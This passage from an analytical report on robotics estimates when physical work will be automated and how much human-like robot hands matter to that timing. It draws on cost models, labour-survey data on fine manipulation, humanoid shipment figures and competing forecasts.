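In the first factory, the finger adds about 0.58 failures a year, which cost $288. With the $400 purchase cost, the total is $688, or about 0.7% of the $96,000 that the robot's work is worth. If one job in a hundred needed a little finger, and all the jobs took about the same time, the finger would earn more than it costs. Boston Dynamics' argument about cost is strongest if the finger adds almost no useful work, or if each breakdown is very expensive.

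Cheaper hands would mainly help home users, while more reliable hands would mainly help factories where a failure stops the line. Halving the price of the finger lowers the threshold for a home robot from 4.3% to 2.3%, but only from 3.4% to 3.2% for a robot in such a factory. Doubling the life of the actuators lowers the factory threshold to 1.9% and makes almost no difference in the home. A household might also value an occasional task at more than $20 an hour, especially if it would otherwise have to hire someone to do it.

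By the same calculation, a simpler hand is sometimes better. A factory robot that only moves boxes gains nothing from a fifth finger, and probably little from a third. For a repair robot, a third or fourth finger could easily be worth adding if it lets the robot hold a drill and pull the trigger with one hand while its other arm holds the work. A fifth is worth adding only if it helps enough with the tasks that four fingers can't handle.

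## What does the answer imply for when physical work is automated?

If some manual work needs a human-like hand, robots can't do it until somebody makes a hand that lasts and sells it at a reasonable price. How much this delays automation depends on what else is missing. The robot also has to be able to control the hand, and few companies will buy a robot that costs more than the people who do the work now.

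### The latest of three dates

In a simple model, a type of work is ready for automation once three conditions are true:

1. The hand can physically do the work and lasts long enough to do it every day.
2. The control is reliable enough, including what the robot sees and feels.
3. The robot does the work more cheaply than people do.

The work is ready to be automated in the year the last of these three conditions becomes true. Companies then need more years to buy and install the robots.

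The answer mainly affects H. If two-finger grippers are enough for some work, H has already passed for that work, and robots can spread as fast as companies can train policies and build machines. If the work needs a human-like hand, engineers first have to develop a durable one, and factories have to make it in large numbers. The choice of hand also affects the other two dates. Extra joints make a hand more expensive and harder to control, although a robot with a human-like hand may learn more from video of people.

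Forecasts that consider only one condition tend to be too early. Suppose each of the three conditions has an even chance of being met by 2032. If they are independent, the chance that all three are met is 12.5%. For an even chance overall, each would need a chance of about 79%. But faster AI research would probably help with all three, so the overall chance is between 12.5% and 50%.

### Boxes, kitchens and broken machines

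The table applies the model to three kinds of work. All the dates are imaginary. "Simple hands" means grippers, three-fingered hands and exchangeable tools.

| Imaginary dates | Moving boxes | Preparing food in a kitchen | Repairing equipment in the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control is reliable enough | 2027 | 2030 | 2036 |
| Simple hands are good enough | 2026 | 2027 | 2029 |
| Robot with simple hands is cheap enough | 2028 | 2031 | 2031 |
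| Ready if simple hands suffice | 2028 | 2031 | 2036 |
| Human-like hands are good enough | Not needed | 2033 | 2033 |
| Robot with human-like hands is cheap enough | Not needed | 2034 | 2035 |
| Ready if food and repair work need human-like hands | 2028 | 2034 | 2036 |

The date when box moving is automated is the same whether or not general-purpose robots need human-like hands, because box moving doesn't require them. The date for kitchen work shifts by three years. Field repair probably requires the most capable hand, but its date doesn't change, because robot control won't be good enough until 2036, and a good human-like hand will exist by then.

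Now suppose that AI progress brings reliable control of repair robots forward to 2030. The robots are then ready for repair work in 2031 if simple hands are enough, but only in 2035, four years later, if they need human-like ones. The type of hand needed therefore matters more the faster the software improves, and matters little if good control is decades away.

### How much work needs fingers?

Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues (2025) report in *Agents, robots, and us*, published by the consultancy McKinsey's research institute, that about 35% of US working hours are spent on physical work. They estimate that existing technology, including laboratory demonstrations, could in theory do physical tasks that take up 13% of all working hours, or over a third of the hours spent on physical work. The report came out in November 2025, before several of the best results with grippers, so the share is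 probably higher now. Its definition of physical work also includes driving, which self-driving lorries can do without hands.

Yee and colleagues believe most physical work still takes fine motor skill, dexterity and awareness of the surroundings that robots can't reliably match. But this claim combines the limits of the hand with the limits of its control, which have to be separated in the model.

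Occupational ratings of "finger dexterity" may be too broad to show how much physical work depends on the hand. O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, rates how important the skill is in each one. Its definition covers precise, coordinated finger movements to grasp, manipulate or assemble very small objects (quoted in the blog California Social Security Attorney, 2018). But Singulariki's *Finger Dexterity*, a tally based on O*NET and employment data, links the skill to 445 occupations with about 84 million workers, more than half of the US workforce.

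A government survey of employers is more useful because it measures time spent on fine manipulation, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Gross and fine manipulation* defines as picking, pinching, touching or otherwise working mainly with the fingers. The 2018 figures leave out keyboard use and sort workers into bands, such as "occasionally", which runs from 2% to a third of the day. The last column of the table shows the possible range for fine manipulation as a share of all working time, calculated by placing every worker at the bottom of their band and then at the top.

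| Occupation group, 2018 | Workers who do fine finger work for at least a third of the day | Possible share of all working time |
|---|---|---|
| All workers | 17% | 8–33% |
| Transport and moving materials | 12% | 6–27% |
| Food preparation and serving | 26% | 11–39% |
| Production | 28% | 13–39% |

These figures suggest that fine finger work takes up a minority of working time, even in factories and kitchens, but that most jobs include some, since only 3% of workers did none.

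The survey is a poor guide to what robots need, though. Picking up a bolt and pressing a touchscreen both count as fine manipulation, but a gripper can do either. Using a drill probably counts as gross manipulation, since holding and operating a tool does, yet a robot needs at least three fingers to use one with a single hand. What counts as fine manipulation also depends on the definition. The 2024 edition of *Gross and fine manipulation* includes keyboard use, and by that definition more than 99.5% of workers do fine manipulation.

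Even the time bands don't separate the three kinds of work in the example. *Occupational Requirements in the United States* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2024) puts 67% of transport and material-moving workers, 71% of food preparation workers and 72% of installation and repair workers in the "occasionally" band, which covers 10 minutes to 2 hours 40 minutes of an eight-hour day.

*How exposed is work to robotics?* (2026) uses O*NET to score occupations by how much of their work robots could affect if the technology were available. Construction, farming, transport and production score highest. Removing any one of the 16 robot capabilities hardly changes the ranking, so the ranking can't show which jobs depend on the hand.

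### Where robots work in late 2026

Over five million industrial robots now work in factories, according to Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (2026). Humanoids, the robots most likely to have human-like hands, add little to that number. The research firm Counterpoint counted just over 38,000 shipped in the first nine months of 2026, as reported in Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026).

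Even that number is uncertain. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists three counts for the first half of the year: 19,100 and 22,000 worldwide, and over 30,000 from Chinese makers alone.

Many of these robots do little manual work. Eastmoney attributes most of the recent growth to parks, shops and other public places. Le Fil Robotique's *AgiBot livre son 20 000e robot* (2026) reports that more than 300 robots from AgiBot, the largest maker, started work in one Chinese theme park in September. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) quotes Alex Zhou, founder of the robot-hand maker LinkerBot, who estimates that about 20,000 humanoids were installed last year but only a few thousand are really working. It also gives a more optimistic estimate from an HSBC analyst that factories account for about half of Chinese demand.

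The table compares four types of robot that do physical work or are preparing for it.

| Robot | End effector | Work | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial arms | Mostly jaws, suction cups and fixed tools | Repeated factory jobs | Over five million |
| Amazon's Vulcan | Paddles with belts, or a suction cup | Stowing and picking goods | Over 500,000 items stowed by 2025 |
| Agility's Digit | Simple exchangeable grippers | Moving boxes | A few robots at each site |
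| Boston Dynamics' Atlas | Four-fingered hand | Learning car-factory jobs | First fleets due in 2026 |

Digit has one of the longest commercial records of any humanoid, but it is still used on a small scale. Agility lists only three robots at the GXO warehouse in Georgia. The 100,000 boxes moved there over two years come to about 200 a day for the whole site, assuming 250 working days a year. Schaeffler, a car-parts maker, has said it uses three Digits, while Agility's slides list eight. Agility earned $174,362 in the first half of 2026 and sold no robots.

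GXO's chief executive, Patrick Kelleher, has said that the company's humanoids haven't paid for themselves yet and that he expects them to take a couple more years to do so. Digit's hands can already lift the boxes, so the remaining conditions for automating this job are control and cost.

Robots look closer to being profitable in other narrow jobs. Nexithon Technologies cites Chinese sewing robots that separate pieces of fabric with 97% success and should pay for themselves in about 18 months. Another robot completed 2,283 tasks without an error in an eight-hour trial. Both examples involve a few fixed movements, so they are weak evidence about general-purpose work.

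### What the makers plan

Agility had nine committed customer sites in October and aims for up to 25 by the end of 2027. It also has an order from a single customer, which has ties to the company, for 1,000 of its new Digit 5 robots. The order is worth more than $300 million over three years, which works out to about $100,000 per robot per year, or $21 an hour if the robot works 4,800 hours a year. At that price, a robot with grippers has to work at nearly human speed to compete with a warehouse worker.

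GXO is also trying a rival robot, Apptronik's Apollo. Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) describes a plan to put up to 1,000 Apollos in warehouses over four years if trials succeed. The first North American robots are due in late 2027.

Boston Dynamics announced in January that its first Atlas fleets would go to Hyundai's robot training centre and to Google DeepMind, and that it would add customers in early 2027. Hyundai, the main owner of Boston Dynamics, is preparing to put tens of thousands of the company's robots in Hyundai factories. HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* lists Tesla's five-fingered Optimus as shipping in 2027.

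Manufacturing can grow quickly once a design is ready. AgiBot built six prototypes in 2023 and delivered its 20,000th robot less than three years after the end of that year. Le Fil Robotique's *UBTECH met en service la super usine intelligente de robots humanoïdes* (2026) reports that another Chinese maker, UBTech, has opened a plant that could build more than 10,000 robots a year. But a plant may build fewer robots than its capacity allows. Agility's plant could also build up to 10,000 a year, and the company has made about ten Digit 5s.

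Automating all physical work in the US is a much larger job. If 35% of the work done by 148 million US workers is physical, that equals the work of about 52 million people. A robot that works at human speed for 4,800 hours a year does the work of about 2.7 people who each work 1,800 hours, so the US would need roughly 19 million robots. Hyundai's planned factory could build 30,000 a year. About 65 factories of that size would take ten years to build them all, even if no robot wore out.

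The number is too high in that it includes driving, and too low in that many robots are still slower than people. Giving each robot two one-motor grippers would require manufacturing about 39 million motors, while giving each two hands like the one on Atlas would require about 500 million.

### Forecasts that disagree

In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) predicts that the dexterity of robots in real use "will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". In the model's terms, he expects both the human-like hand and its control to arrive late.

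But Brooks expects automation to continue in the meantime. He writes that robots' dexterity may improve markedly within ten years and still be pathetic by human standards. He also expects large markets for special-purpose grippers that handle, for instance, fruit, clothing or small mechanical parts. Someone who thinks grippers are enough for most work could accept his prediction about hands and still expect a lot of automation by 2036.

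The heads of humanoid companies are far more optimistic. Brooks cites one who expects humanoids in 10% of US households by 2030, and says such companies promise that robots will soon learn human-like dexterity. There are about 130 million US households, so 10% would mean 13 million robots. If makers ship 55,000 humanoids in 2026, reaching that total by the end of 2030 would require them to multiply their output by about 3.6 every year and send every robot to an American home. Shipments did nearly quadruple in the year to mid-2026, but from a very low base, and most of the robots did not go to homes.

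Not all company leaders agree. Brooks quotes Kaan Dogrusoz, the head of Weave Robotics, who compared today's humanoids to the Newton, Apple's failed hand-held computer, as the right idea before the technology was ready. But Brooks overstates his case when he lists a lack of any practical work among the problems with humanoids, since Digit had been moving boxes at GXO since 2024.

Yee and colleagues are more cautious than most makers. They name dexterity as one of the main hurdles for humanoids and say adoption of automation may take decades. They also think the price of an advanced humanoid must fall from $150,000–500,000 to about $20,000–50,000 before many companies buy one. An extra finger that costs a few hundred dollars hardly matters at today's prices, but it would on a $20,000 robot.

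The widest disagreement is about whether history is a good guide to when physical work will be automated. *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (Brooks, August 2026) argues that research ideas take ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, that hardware then takes decades to spread, and that reshaping an economy takes more than 50 years of use at scale. In 1987, Brooks first saw a talk about a self-driving car on a motorway, and such cars are still a small share of traffic. When a reader asked whether generative AI might shorten these cycles to about ten years, Brooks replied that people always imagine their own time is different.

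Brooks's examples don't refute the reader's point, because people did the research in all of them. They show little about how fast research goes when AI does much of it. Someone can hold the reader's view whether or not they think robots need human-like hands. If grippers suffice, faster AI research removes the main obstacle directly, because a company can copy a better policy to every robot it has already sold. If robots need human-like hands, AI also has to speed up hardware development.

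### How far could AI speed up a better hand?

AI can help with design. Software has already designed a two-fingered hand from recordings of people, and simulations can test thousands of joint layouts without building any of them.

However, many complex hands have already been designed. Gasgoo's *Dextrous Hands* (2026) reports that more than 20 companies showed such hands at a Shanghai conference in July. Several had 20 to 22 degrees of freedom, and one of those weighed only 740 grams with a rated load of 30 kg. *Robot hands get cheaper, but factories still want proof* (Wang, 2026) reports that competition between Chinese suppliers is lowering prices, but makers still have to show that these hands do industrial work reliably and at a competitive cost.

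Better software can't easily shorten the time needed to prove that a robot hand is reliable. Suppose a factory wants a hand that lasts two years at 4,800 hours a year. Running a test hand day and night for those 9,600 hours takes 400 days, or about 13 months. Engineers can shorten the test by overloading the hand. The life of a ball bearing falls with the cube of the load, so 50% more load wears bearings out 3.4 times as fast and cuts their test to about four months. But tendons, wiring and rubber skin follow different rules, and an overload can break parts that would never fail in normal use.

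The next table shows how much time AI might save. The durations are hypothetical, except for those of the wear tests just described. Each round consists of designing and testing a hand. Construction of the factory starts after the last test.

| Scenario | Design per round | Test per round | Rounds | Factory | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help from AI | 12 months | 13 months | 2 | 24 months | 74 months |
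| Design ten times as fast | 1.2 months | 13 months | 2 | 24 months | 52 months |
| Faster tests as well | 1.2 months | 4 months | 2 | 24 months | 34 months |
| Only one round needed | 1.2 months | 4 months | 1 | 24 months | 29 months |

Making design ten times as fast saves only 30% of the time. AI could save more by predicting wear well enough to shorten the tests or avoid the second round, but it would need data from hands that had worn out. Those data will become easier to get as more companies use robot hands.

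By the last row, building the factory takes most of the time. A company can start building before the tests end, though it may then have to change the machinery. It can also buy parts from firms that already make them in volume, as Boston Dynamics does with actuators from Hyundai Mobis, a large car-parts maker. With that kind of head start, a durable human-like hand could plausibly go from a good prototype to mass production in two or three years. Without it, or if the first designs wear out early, five years or more seems more likely.

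A long record of use takes even more time to build. Brooks reports that a robot from his former company, Rethink Robotics, had run for 35,236 hours in an Oregon factory when it stopped work in late 2025. Even a robot running around the clock would need four years to reach that total. Buyers probably won't insist on that much before a first order, but a factory that would lose thousands of dollars from each breakdown might want at least a year or two of evidence.

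### From the first useful robot to nearly all the work

"When will robots do manual work?" has at least three answers, and the hand matters more to each than to the one before.

The first useful deployments have already happened. Companies that sell robots with grippers look for jobs that suit grippers, such as moving boxes or folding towels, so the lack of a human-like hand delays this stage very little.

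Next, robots could do most of the tasks in a type of work and leave the rest to people. Whether this is profitable depends partly on how close those people are. Suppose ten kitchen robots work in one building and each needs help 5% of the time, at random. Two or more would need help at once only about 9% of the time, so one person could look after all ten, and a somewhat limited hand would be tolerable.

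In field repair, the nearest person may be an hour away. Suppose a robot's visit costs $150, a mechanic's visit costs $200, and the mechanic has to come whenever the robot fails. The robot saves money only if it fails on fewer than a quarter of its visits. If a repair has 20 steps and the robot's hand can't manage a random 2% of steps, the robot fails on 33% of visits and loses money. If a better hand reduces that 2% to 1%, the robot fails on 18% of visits and saves money. A small improvement in the hand can therefore determine whether most of this kind of work is worth automating.

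Automating nearly all physical tasks is the hardest stage because it includes rare ones, such as reaching a clip behind a pipe, picking up a screw while holding a screwdriver in the same hand, or untying a child's knotted shoelace. The timing of this stage is the most likely to depend on progress in human-like hands. Manufacturers could bring the date forward by designing connectors and packaging that grippers can handle, but people will keep using the old ones for decades.

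Some of the last physical tasks to be automated may have little to do with fingers. Brooks gives the example of helping a frail person out of bed or onto a toilet. The robot needs strong arms that respond gently when the person leans on them, and it must not fall on anyone.
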